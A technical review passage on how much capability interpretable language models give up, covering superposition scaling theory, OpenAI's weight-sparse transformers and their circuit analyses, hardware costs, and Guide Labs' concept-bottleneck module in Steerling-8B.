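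The second assumption is doubtful. Liu and colleagues compared their theory with four families of open language models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They found that the part of the loss that depends on size is inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. But they treated each token as one feature and looked for superposition only in the final weights that score tokens. As Shi and colleagues point out, their comparison therefore does not show what drives the loss in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that depth matters, and expect it to matter more beyond 70 billion parameters, where developers mostly add layers.

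Later work has extended the theory more than it has tested it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) combines three laws, in which one part of the loss falls in inverse proportion to width, another in inverse proportion to depth, and a third as training time to the power −1/3. The Pythia language models fit all three. If these exponents hold for any network with superposition, a constraint that preserves superposition should change only the coefficients. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) finds that the speed of learning in a toy network without superposition depends on the statistics of the data. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate phase in which a toy network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some. A constraint that only reduces superposition might put a network in that phase, with a penalty between those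 of preserving superposition and removing it.

None of these papers measures how much performance a language model loses when superposition is removed. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones.

### The argument that a readable model may be just as good

The case against a penalty comes from research on a different kind of model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare instead of trying to explain black boxes, and she rejects the idea that doing so must reduce accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people never try to build an interpretable model. If so, a penalty measured on the first few attempts is only an upper bound on what a better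 design would lose.

Rudin supports this view with the Rashomon-set argument, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set for a task is the set of all models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best achievable. The argument has three premises:

1. For many tasks the Rashomon set is large, and the models in it differ from one another.
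2. A large and varied set of models probably contains a readable one.
3. Developers can find the readable model at a reasonable cost.

All three are plausible for a table with twenty columns of medical or criminal records. The columns already have meanings, and the outcomes are so noisy that many different rules predict them about equally well. A readable model can be a short list of rules, and a computer can search a great many such lists.

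Language models also have large Rashomon sets. Elhage and colleagues note that transforming a representation and then undoing the transformation in the weights that follow changes the numbers inside the model but leaves its function exactly the same. But a frontier developer can tolerate only a small increase in loss, because even a small gap takes a lot of compute to close.

The inference that a large set of models that perform equally well will include a readable one is much weaker for language. Language models with equally low loss may organize information differently, but they probably all need to store a great deal of it. Adler and Shavit cite earlier work by Anthropic researchers, who identified about twelve million interpretable features in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. A model that needs so many features cannot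 be short enough to read like a list of rules. At best, it could be a very large model with readable parts, and the capacity argument would still apply to it.

Still, some polysemantic neurons may not result from limited capacity. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can respond to several features even when the features' directions are all at right angles, because those directions may not line up with the neurons. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed in small networks that random starting weights can lead several features to share a neuron even when others are free. In such cases, a readable model of the same size and accuracy could exist. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained language models has these causes.

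A readable language model is also harder to find. A computer can search short rule lists systematically, but developers of language models depend on gradient-based training, which may never reach a readable solution even if one exists. The Rashomon-set argument also has no clear implication for scale. Larger networks have more room for dedicated features, but with more training data, models that used to perform equally well can differ in performance.

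### Removing superposition or adding a readable layer

Forcing most weights to be zero still allows superposition, but it discourages features from sharing neurons. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons. Every extra neuron needs its own nonzero connections, so a tight limit on their number favours giving each feature a neuron of its own. If the capacity and scaling arguments are right, the compute multiplier should be large on ordinary hardware and grow with scale. The penalty measured in nonzero weights alone should stay roughly constant, and there should be none for polysemantic neurons that arose by accident. Researchers can test this by plotting the loss of sparse networks against both hardware time and the number of nonzero weights.

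A concept module works differently. It rewrites the hidden state as

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{K} c_j v_j + r,$$

where $v_j$ is the vector for concept $j$, $c_j$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $r$ is the unexplained residual. The concept vectors may overlap, so $K$ can be much larger than $d$, and the layers before the module can use superposition as freely as before. The exponents of the scaling law should therefore stay the same. The theories leave room for a change in the coefficient, because training has to serve both prediction and the concepts, and for the module's own arithmetic.

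The extra arithmetic becomes a smaller share of the total as the model grows, if the number of concepts stays fixed. Suppose a module has $K = 100{,}000$ concepts, with one vector to detect each and another to write it back. In a model of width $d$, the module has $2Kd$ weights, while a standard transformer with $L$ layers has about $12Ld^2$. With 12 layers and a width of 1,000, the module more than doubles the number of weights and thus, roughly, the arithmetic per token. With 100 layers and a width of 10,000, it adds less than 2 percent.

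Concepts should also be easier to separate in wider models. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) that a layer's width must grow roughly as $k^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for one fixed linear map to read any $k$ simultaneously active features with small error. A layer ten times wider could therefore separate about three times as many active concepts. Real text may need less width than this worst case, but larger models should still have an advantage unless they also have more concepts active at once. These arguments are consistent with the small, fixed offset that Guide Labs reports.

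This prediction depends heavily on the residual. If the module passes $r$ on to the output, the model can keep any information that the concepts miss, and the module need not reduce capability much. If the developer removes $r$, the output can depend only on the concepts. A fixed set of concepts would probably leave out distinctions that a growing model could otherwise learn, which would raise the loss floor and make the compute multiplier increase without limit. Letting more of the output come from the residual can therefore reduce the penalty, but that part of the output is not readable. A small penalty is informative only together with a measurement of how much the output depends on the residual.

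## Networks with mostly zero weights

The estimate of 100 to 1000 times comes from small transformers that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained on Python code. Much of this penalty probably arises because the hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. A developer considering such networks needs to know how much of the penalty better hardware and training code could remove, and what benefits come from keeping most weights at zero.

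### Training with a limit on nonzero weights

Gao and colleagues used a transformer much like GPT-2, in most experiments with 8 layers and vectors of length 2,048. They trained it with AdamW, a standard optimizer. At each step AdamW computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then adjusts each weight using running averages of that weight's past gradients and of their squares, which researchers call the Adam moments. After every adjustment, the researchers kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix:

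$$W_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \tilde W_{ij} & \text{if } |\tilde W_{ij}| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest in the matrix,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde W$ is the matrix after AdamW's adjustment, and $k$ is the number of weights that may stay nonzero. The number of nonzero weights in the whole network is its $L_0$. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough, so training determines which connections exist as well as their strengths.

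The network starts dense, and the limit $k$ on nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest networks. By the end, about one weight in 1000 is nonzero in the sparsest networks. Gao and colleagues also set three quarters of the activations (the values that the units pass on) to zero. They left one set of weights dense, a table of which token tends to follow which, because it lowers the loss and is easy to read.

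Two of OpenAI's GPT-4 models generated the training text, which was 35 billion tokens of Python code. The researchers made 10 billion of these tokens especially simple and repetitive, hoping that interesting circuits would appear in smaller networks. They did not test whether this helped, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to ordinary code, let alone general text.

### Circuit size as a measure of interpretability

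To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the correct continuation is `.add` if a variable was defined earlier as a set and `+=` if it was defined as a string.

For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performs it. They gave every unit an on/off switch, froze the switched-off units at their average values, and trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of active units. A circuit had to reach a task loss of 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right answer. Its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting its units, and the interpretability score is the geometric mean of the circuit sizes across all tasks.

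By this measure, the circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with a similar pretraining loss. The measure somewhat favours sparse networks, because the search removes whole units, not individual connections. If ten units in a dense network each connect to ten others, they add 100 connections to the count. In a sparse network, most of those connections are zero and are not counted.

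Small circuits are useful only if people can understand them. Gao and colleagues spent about a day studying each of three circuits. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 units and 9 connections, and its four main components have only 41 connections to the entire network. Another circuit decides whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The researchers found that the full network did fail on long lists, as did dense networks of similar capability.

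More complex behaviour was harder to trace. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and units that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could easily have found this circuit without already knowing the task.

### How size and sparsity change the trade-off

When Gao and colleagues held the total number of weights fixed and made more of them zero, the circuits shrank but the pretraining loss rose. When they held the number of nonzero weights ($L_0$) fixed and made the network wider, both the loss and the circuit size fell. In a wider network, training can place the same number of nonzero weights in more positions, and each unit has fewer of them.

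This fits the counting argument that readability needs many more units but hardly any more nonzero weights. A dense network is the limiting case in which every weight is nonzero. If the trend extends that far, a sparse network should have a lower loss than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights ($L_0$), so sparsity would carry no performance penalty per nonzero weight.

More training text lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not have the same benefit as more width. If a developer followed Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase text along with network size, the extra text would make a sparse network more capable but less interpretable.

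Gao and colleagues (ICML 2026) report that keeping these networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey of the field, still lists this limit and the large amount of compute the method needs as its main problems.

### Where the factor of 100 to 1000 comes from

Gao and colleagues give the figure as a rough range for both training and running the networks, and do not divide it among its causes. A simple calculation suggests that most of it comes from multiplying by zeros. A transformer with 8 layers and a width of 2,048 has about 400 million weights. If one in 1000 is nonzero, only 400,000 of them affect the output, but a graphics processor that multiplies by every zero does as much work per token as it would for a dense network of the same size. The compute multiplier would be 100 if a dense network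 with 4 million weights reached the same loss on the same text, and 1000 if one with 400,000 weights did.

Skipping the zeros is difficult because processors handle numbers in blocks. Nvidia's H100 does most of its arithmetic in Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The processor copies a block from its main memory into a small, fast memory nearby and uses each number many times before loading the next block. If the nonzero weights are scattered at random, it must either copy mostly zeros or fetch the weights one at a time. When it fetches them one at a time, it usually cannot use the Tensor Cores, which can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

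By this ratio alone, skipping zeros should save time once fewer than about 6 percent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it helped only below 1 percent, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time. If the time fell in proportion to the number of nonzero weights below that point, multiplying by a matrix with one nonzero weight in 1000 would be about ten times faster than multiplying by a dense one of the same size. Running a finished sparse network might then take 10 to 100 times the compute of its dense baseline, instead of 100 to 1000 times.

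Training would gain less, because much of the work stays dense even when the weights are sparse. For each weight matrix, training computes three products that take about the same amount of arithmetic: the layer's output, the gradient passed back to earlier layers, and the gradient of the weights. The last one multiplies two dense matrices, and the present method needs every entry of the result because any weight now at zero might become large enough to keep. Even if the other two products took no time, training would be at most three times faster.

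Starting with a dense network also limits how much faster training can be. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, it drops below 1 percent only at the very end of that half. Code that skips zeros would therefore speed up little more than the second half, making training as a whole at most about twice as fast. For the largest networks, which become sparse over the first 80 percent of training, the limit is about 1.25 times.

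### What engineering could recover

Gao and colleagues regard most of the problems in training as solvable and suggest a remedy for each.

| Source of extra compute | Possible remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered zeros prevent the use of Tensor Cores | Skip zeros on the chip's other units | Faster below 1 percent nonzero weights |
| The same | Require two zeros in every group of four weights, which Tensor Cores can use | At most twice as fast, usually less |
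| Weight gradients stay dense | Approximate the choice of weights, or spread it over many steps | Untested in these networks |
| Adam moments stay dense | Drop most of them, or use a simpler optimizer | Dropping them made training noticeably worse |
| The network starts dense | Become sparse within the first few steps | Similar final loss in some tests |
| Finding the largest entries is slow | Search for a cutoff value instead of sorting | Large speed-ups |
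| Many neurons stop contributing ("dead" neurons) | Restart them with better initial weights | Untested in these networks |

Some of these remedies depend on others. Code that skips zeros saves little training time unless the weight gradients are sparse too, but restricting the gradients makes it harder to find good connections during training. An independent replication in 2026 ran about three times faster than OpenAI's public training code, so the original implementation left room for improvement, but a factor of three is small compared with a factor of 100.

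Some of the hardware inefficiency would remain even on a chip built for sparse networks. In a dense multiplication, numbers move between neighbouring circuits in a fixed pattern. A sparse multiplication needs wiring that can carry any weight from memory to any arithmetic circuit, and this wiring takes up space that could hold more of those circuits. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it impossible for weight-sparse networks of this kind to multiply matrices as fast as dense ones.

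Sparse networks could still conceivably match dense ones in capability for the same money. Gao has argued separately that the freedom to choose any connections might make a sparse network capable enough to offset slower hardware, and that a sparse chip might come close to a dense one in energy efficiency. But Gao also thinks that merely catching up with existing dense networks would take immense investment. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever train frontier models directly with the method. They hope instead to understand one moderately sized network completely and apply the lessons to larger ones.

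### Why a better frontier does not mean a smaller multiplier

OpenAI presents the effect of size as encouraging because larger sparse networks can be both more capable and more interpretable. However, its plot shows only how circuit size varies with pretraining loss, not how much compute a dense network would have needed to reach the same loss, so it can't be used to tell whether the compute multiplier is falling.

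Doubling a sparse network's width while keeping $L_0$ and the amount of training text fixed gives each weight matrix four times as many entries. The additional entries are all zeros, but on ordinary hardware they quadruple the compute. For the multiplier to stay the same, the loss would have to fall by as much as a dense network's does with four times the compute, which is about 8 percent on Madsen and colleagues' floorless curve. If the loss fell by only 3 percent, a dense network could have made the same gain with 1.7 times the compute. The multiplier would then be 2.4 times as large, even though the sparse network would have moved to a better point on OpenAI's plot.

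The gains from width may be small. Gao and colleagues note that recording which $L_0$ of a network's $N$ weights are nonzero takes roughly $L_0 \log N$ bits. If $L_0$ stays fixed while $N$ grows from 100 million to 10 billion, $\log_2 N$ rises from about 27 to 33, so the network can use 25 percent more bits to specify its connections. The arithmetic per token on ordinary hardware increases 100 times. Bits do not translate directly into loss, but the network is unlikely to improve nearly as much as a dense one would with 100 times the compute.

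A developer could instead increase $L_0$ in proportion to $N$. The network's capacity would then grow about as fast as its compute, so the multiplier might stay level. But this would soon push $L_0$ past tens of millions, where the researchers have had trouble keeping networks interpretable. Measuring the trend would require an IsoFLOP sweep of both kinds of network with circuit size held roughly constant.

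### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is valuable only if it performs the task in the same way as the full network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a strict test of this. Among other things, the test replaces the value of each supposedly irrelevant unit with one from unrelated text instead of its average. In early experiments, the researchers found this much harder to pass, but they argue that averages are still a reasonable choice.

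The 2026 replication found more serious problems, but its results on circuit size support the original finding. It used networks trained on simple English stories and measured circuit size by counting units instead of connections, which removes the built-in advantage that sparse networks have when researchers count connections. Sparse networks had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and on the third only some of them did.

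The replication then ran the search on a nonsensical task, in which the correct continuation of a sentence about a boy or a girl was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Nothing in training would have taught the network this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, with "he" or "she" as the correct answers, needed about 10 units. The search can therefore create a behaviour by choosing which units to switch off, as well as find one that already exists.

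Some circuits for sensible tasks were also misleading. In the full network, one attention head attended to the name earlier in the sentence, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. Another unit responded to male names in the full network and to female names in the circuit.

The clearest failure came from a task in which one person urges another to do something and the network must choose "him" or "her". The replication searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, then tested them on sentences in which both had the same gender. The full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on the same-gender sentences. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit that was accurate enough on the original sentences, but many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender ones. They probably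 detected the gender of the person the pronoun didn't refer to and predicted the opposite.

These failures may be partly due to the replication's method, which fixed switched-off units at zero instead of at their averages because this gave smaller circuits. They also concern the search for circuits, not sparse training itself. A stricter search could switch off many different random or deliberately unfavourable sets of units, so that errors would be less likely to cancel out. Until someone repeats the comparison with such a search, it is uncertain whether sparse circuits are about 16 times smaller than dense ones.

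### Explaining individual weights

Another way to test the benefit of sparsity is to explain the weights one at a time, without searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed. A language model then used those passages to write a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`".

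Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim checked a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. Doing so had to recover at least 75 percent of the weight's effect on the loss, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25 percent. The rule also could not apply to more than half of the text. They tested OpenAI's sparse network, a sparse and a dense network from the replication (which they credit to Drori, 2026), and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model.

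| Network | Weights with a rule that works on one new text sample | Weights with a rule that works reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the layers of neurons. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the summary of the work for the ICML conference, gives ranges of 17 to 35 percent for sparse networks and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These ranges match the easier test and show a smaller gap than the stricter test does.

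In one example, a neuron in OpenAI's network responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The method found a separate rule for each weight, with different weights responding to numbers of one, two or three digits. A label such as "detects numbers" would leave out this detail.

The result supports the claim that sparsity makes weights easier to read, and it does not depend on the disputed search for circuits. But the networks were not matched by loss, so part of the gap might reflect differences in capability. The rules explain only when a weight matters, not what it does, and most nonzero weights in the sparse networks still had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their percentages as a lower bound, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meaning or earlier parts of a text. The percentages changed by up to 30 points depending on which language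 model wrote the rules, although the order of the four networks stayed the same.

### Sparsity that suits the hardware

Gao expects that interpretability won't require every weight matrix to be irregularly sparse, and that a less demanding constraint could provide most of the benefit. More regular sparsity is an obvious candidate.

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) made the activations sparse and left the weights dense. Before each layer of neurons, their ParityTransformer rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large, fixed dictionary. The processor calculates each feature's direction from its number in the dictionary, which is faster than loading it from memory. They estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters, the network takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense one of similar capability.

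This multiplier is far below 100, but it is probably too low because the dense baseline used more compute than necessary. The baseline had as many parameters as the ParityTransformer and reached a similar loss after 3 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion for the ParityTransformer. Three billion tokens is only about 2.3 per parameter, far below the usual optimum of about 20. A smaller dense network trained on more text would probably have reached the same loss with less compute.

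Mixture-of-experts networks already skip most of their weights for each token, in whole blocks that suit the hardware. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) speculates, based on a trend, that using ever smaller fractions of the experts could make networks more interpretable and might remove the capability penalty. Gao and colleagues are interested in combining expert blocks with sparse weights, partly because the blocks might let a network have more nonzero weights without becoming unreadable.

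Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, tested a structured version of the idea. Their network has 768 small experts in each layer and uses 38 of them for each token. Every expert can read the whole hidden state, which has 768 entries, but can write to only one entry, different for each expert in the layer. If the output weights of all the experts formed one large matrix, only one entry in 768 would be nonzero, close to the density of OpenAI's sparsest networks. Because the zeros follow a fixed pattern, the processor never has to store them or multiply by them.

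The researchers trained two networks of each type on 10 billion tokens, with nearly equal compute per token. To measure readability, they had a language model describe each entry of a layer's output from passages where that entry was strongly active. They then scored how much better the description fit new passages for that entry than passages for other entries.

| Network | Loss (nats) | Readability score |
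|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The constrained network performed no worse than the dense one, but it had more than twice as many parameters. The standard mixture-of-experts network is the fairer baseline because it also benefits from skipping experts. Its loss was 0.197 nats lower than the constrained network's, although it used 3.3 percent more arithmetic. On the floorless curve from Madsen and colleagues, the constrained network would need about four times the compute to close that gap. A developer already using a mixture of experts would therefore lose a good deal of capability by adding the constraint.

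The constrained network was also only slightly more readable than a dense network interpreted with a post-hoc method. When Mankash and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to the dense network, the autoencoder's features scored 0.489, close to the constrained network's 0.523, and the dense network kept all of its capability. The constrained network's advantage is that its readable entries are part of the computation, so researchers can change them without translating to and from an autoencoder's features.

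## Routing predictions through named concepts

Sparse weights and small experts change every layer, whereas Guide Labs constrains only the last step, where the network turns its final hidden state into scores for candidate tokens. The company's concept module splits the hidden state into named parts just before that step and leaves the underlying transformer, called the backbone, unchanged. Guide Labs reports a correspondingly small penalty, but Madsen and colleagues do not give its size in nats or compute, so readers can test the claim only indirectly.

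### How the bottleneck loosened

The module is based on the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. This model first estimates which labelled concepts from a list are present, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone, so it loses any information that the list leaves out.

Later designs restored some of that information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues relaxed the bottleneck in 2022 to recover accuracy. In 2024, a team that included Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, extended the idea to generative models and added a channel of unlabelled concepts, because no fixed list of concepts captures everything in the input.

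For language, Sun and colleagues (2025) used concept lists made for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack language models (2023) gave each token interpretable "sense vectors" instead of using named concepts. Madsen and colleagues note that the Backpack models and the designs of Koh, Espinosa Zarlenga and Ismail were all built at a much smaller scale than Steerling-8B, with far fewer concepts.

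### From hidden state to score

The module begins with two small networks, or heads, that read the hidden state $h$. The known head gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts a strength between 0 and 1. The unknown head does the same for 101,196 concepts without labels, whose meaning training is free to choose. Each concept also has a learned vector, just as each token does. The module multiplies the vectors by their strengths and adds them up:

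$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j.$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the strength and vector of known concept $i$, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of unknown concept $j$. Whatever the two sums fail to reproduce is the unexplained residual, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The output layer is linear, so the score of a token $y$ splits exactly into three parts:

$$\ell_y = s_k + s_u + s_\varepsilon.$$

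Each part of a token's score is the product of one of the vectors $\hat{k}$, $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$ with the token's own vector $W_y$. For example, if a concept for baking has a strength of 0.8 and the product of its vector with the vector for "flour" is 2.5, baking adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the score of "flour". In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute, so an explanation lists at most 160 concepts.

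The vectors $\hat{k}$, $\hat{u}$ and $\varepsilon$ always add up to $h$, so as long as the residual is kept, a trained network gives exactly the scores its backbone would give without the module. Any loss of capability must come from the module's effect on training or from the compute it uses. A developer could also skip the module when nobody needs an explanation or an edit, and generate text at the normal speed.

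### How the concepts get their meaning

Guide Labs built its own concept library because existing ones were too narrow or contained only single words. A language model tagged 44 million short chunks of text, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. The researchers grouped the tags into clusters, had the language model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

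In a test of 100 of the resulting concepts, volunteers saw only the words most associated with each concept, and in 55 percent of their ratings they judged that the words formed a recognizable idea. On a subset of 34 concepts, people scored the library's names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50. But nearly all the labels describe subject matter. About 80 cover tone and just 8 cover categories relevant to alignment, so the current library would probably be little help for monitoring a model's motives.

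Training combines four losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}.$$

The first loss is the usual prediction loss. The second compares the known concepts with the labels. A label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$, where $k_{c,t}$ is the strength of concept $c$ at token $t$. For example, if a concept has a strength of 0.5 at three tokens and 0 elsewhere, the probability is 0.875. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known concepts miss, and the independence loss penalizes overlap between the two groups.

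The last two losses adjust only the unknown head, so only the prediction loss and the concept loss train the backbone. Early in training, the output layer often receives the correct concept labels in place of the known head's unreliable predictions. The residual is randomly zeroed throughout training, at a rate of 30 percent in the scaling experiment, so that the network can't depend on it too heavily.

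### The module's compute

Madsen and colleagues add the module to their formula for the training compute per token:

$$6P + 12LdN + 12dn + 6(2dR + Rm).$$

The first two terms are the backbone's. The third covers the $n$ known concepts, and the last covers the $m$ unknown ones, whose vectors the researchers compressed to a rank of $R = 256$. Applying the formula to the networks in the scaling experiment shows how quickly the backbone outgrows the module:

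| Backbone parameters | Module's share of all parameters | Extra training compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 89% | 191% |
| 85 million | 55% | 52% |
| 400 million | 26% | 19% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 5 billion | 5% | 4% |

In Steerling-8B, the module holds about 4 percent of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect it to hold less than 1 percent at frontier scale. That forecast assumes the library does not grow, although they hope to eventually expand it to millions of concepts.

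The formula leaves out the compute used to label the corpus. Labelling would add only a little over 2 percent to Steerling-8B's training compute, but for the smallest network in the table, labelling a token with the 0.6-billion-parameter labelling model takes about eight times as much compute as training the backbone on it. Including labelling would therefore make the penalty larger for small networks and make it fall faster with scale. A 24-billion-parameter model tagged the original sample, and this tagging would add about 1 percent to Steerling-8B's compute if the model read and wrote about 400 tokens per chunk.

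### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of networks on the same web text: an ordinary next-token transformer, a diffusion transformer that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, and a version of each with the concept module. For each family, they ran an IsoFLOP sweep, training four to six network sizes at each of four compute budgets.

| Family | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss in nats (90% interval) |
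|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The diffusion losses are estimates of an upper bound, so they can be compared only with each other. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each backbone and that the performance penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale.

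In the company's description, Madsen and colleagues write of three orders of magnitude of compute, but their budgets span less than that. They run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs for the ordinary families, a factor of about 17, and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ for the constrained ones, a factor of about 31. The constrained families start higher because the module would be much larger than the backbone at the lowest budget.

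The word "fixed" is also hard to justify. Each exponent comes from fitting a single line to four points, so the difference between two exponents is always a single number, and the fit cannot show whether it would stay the same at larger scales.

### Why the constrained networks seem to catch up

A steeper exponent means the constrained network's loss falls faster with compute, but the fitted exponents are too favorable to take literally. By the formula for curves with unequal exponents, each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the compute multiplier by a factor of 1.4 for the next-token pair and 1.8 for the diffusion pair. If the constrained network's loss were 5 percent higher at 10²⁰ FLOPs, it would overtake its baseline at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs for the next-token pair and 1.3 × 10²¹ for the diffusion pair, both below the 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs that Steerling-8B used.

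The fitted irreducible losses also favor both constrained families, by about 0.7 nats, which is even less believable. With the residual in place, an ordinary transformer can compute anything that a network with the module can. The concept labels might help the network learn faster, but they can't lower the best loss that any transformer could reach. The wide intervals overlap within each pair, so the data are compatible with equal irreducible losses.

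Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curve to the concept library. Because the library is the same size in every network, it is largest relative to the smallest ones, which raises their losses and makes the curve look steeper than it would be at larger scales. This is plausible, but the module's computation accounts for only part of the effect. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the best network for 10¹⁹ FLOPs has about 300 million parameters, and the module adds roughly 25 percent to its computation. For 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the best network has about 1.6 billion parameters, and the module adds about 9 percent. That difference would steepen the exponent by about 0.002, whereas the next-token exponent changed by 0.010.

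The rest may come from small networks' difficulty in representing so many concepts at once. It may also come from tuning, since every network in the experiment used the same peak learning rate. The best rate usually changes with network size and could also depend on whether the network has the module.

A direct comparison at equal compute would avoid most of these problems, and the experiment includes the runs needed for one. It trained both kinds of network at 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and it trained the ordinary networks at 10²⁰ and the constrained ones at 1.1 × 10²⁰. The extra 10 percent of compute in the last pair lowers the loss by only about 0.6 percent. But Madsen and colleagues show these losses only as points on a graph, and their table of fitted constants omits the coefficients that set the height of each curve. Without those numbers, nobody can convert the offset into a compute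 multiplier.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same company. The researchers trained three sizes of each model family and fitted straight lines to loss against compute on logarithmic axes. They called the lines for models with and without concepts "essentially parallel" and described interpretability as a "fixed tax". Parallel lines imply that models with concepts need a constant multiple of the compute to reach the same loss, while the 2026 exponents imply that this multiple falls with scale.

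The later experiment used the better method, because it searched for the best network size at each budget. Ismail and colleagues also described a module without a residual, so the two experiments may have tested slightly different designs. Neither showed any sign that the multiplier grows within the range tested. That is the most useful result so far for developers, although the multiplier itself is unknown.

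### What Steerling-8B adds

Steerling-8B is a demanding test of the fitted curves because it used about 250 times as much compute as the largest runs in the scaling experiment. The law with a floor predicted its loss to within 0.11 nats. This suggests that a developer can forecast the loss of a constrained network reasonably well, but measuring the penalty would also require a forecast for the dense baseline and a dense model to check it against. Some of the agreement may be luck, since the small networks saw only web text while Steerling-8B also trained on synthetic text, code, mathematics and academic papers.

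Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent over seven benchmarks, about 11 percent lower than the other models' mean of 57.8. The others ranged from 48.2 percent for Llama 2 7B to 67.3 percent for OLMo 2 7B, and Steerling-8B scored about 23 percent lower than the best. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. On a harder set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent and five open models averaged 45.4.

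The company estimates that the other models used 2 to 16 times more compute, which would explain at least part of the gap. But they also differed in training data, and most predict the next token instead of filling in masks. Guide Labs' own training run shows how much such differences matter. Near the end of pretraining, the researchers were masking so many tokens that the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They then trained for another 150 billion tokens with lighter masking and more code and mathematics. This increased the training text by only an eighth but raised the average score by 10 percentage points.

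Choices unrelated to the concept module can therefore change the scores as much as a large capability penalty would. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can be useful, but to isolate the penalty, Guide Labs would have to train an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same text without the module. That would be expensive for a small company, since pretraining Steerling-8B took about 161,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s.

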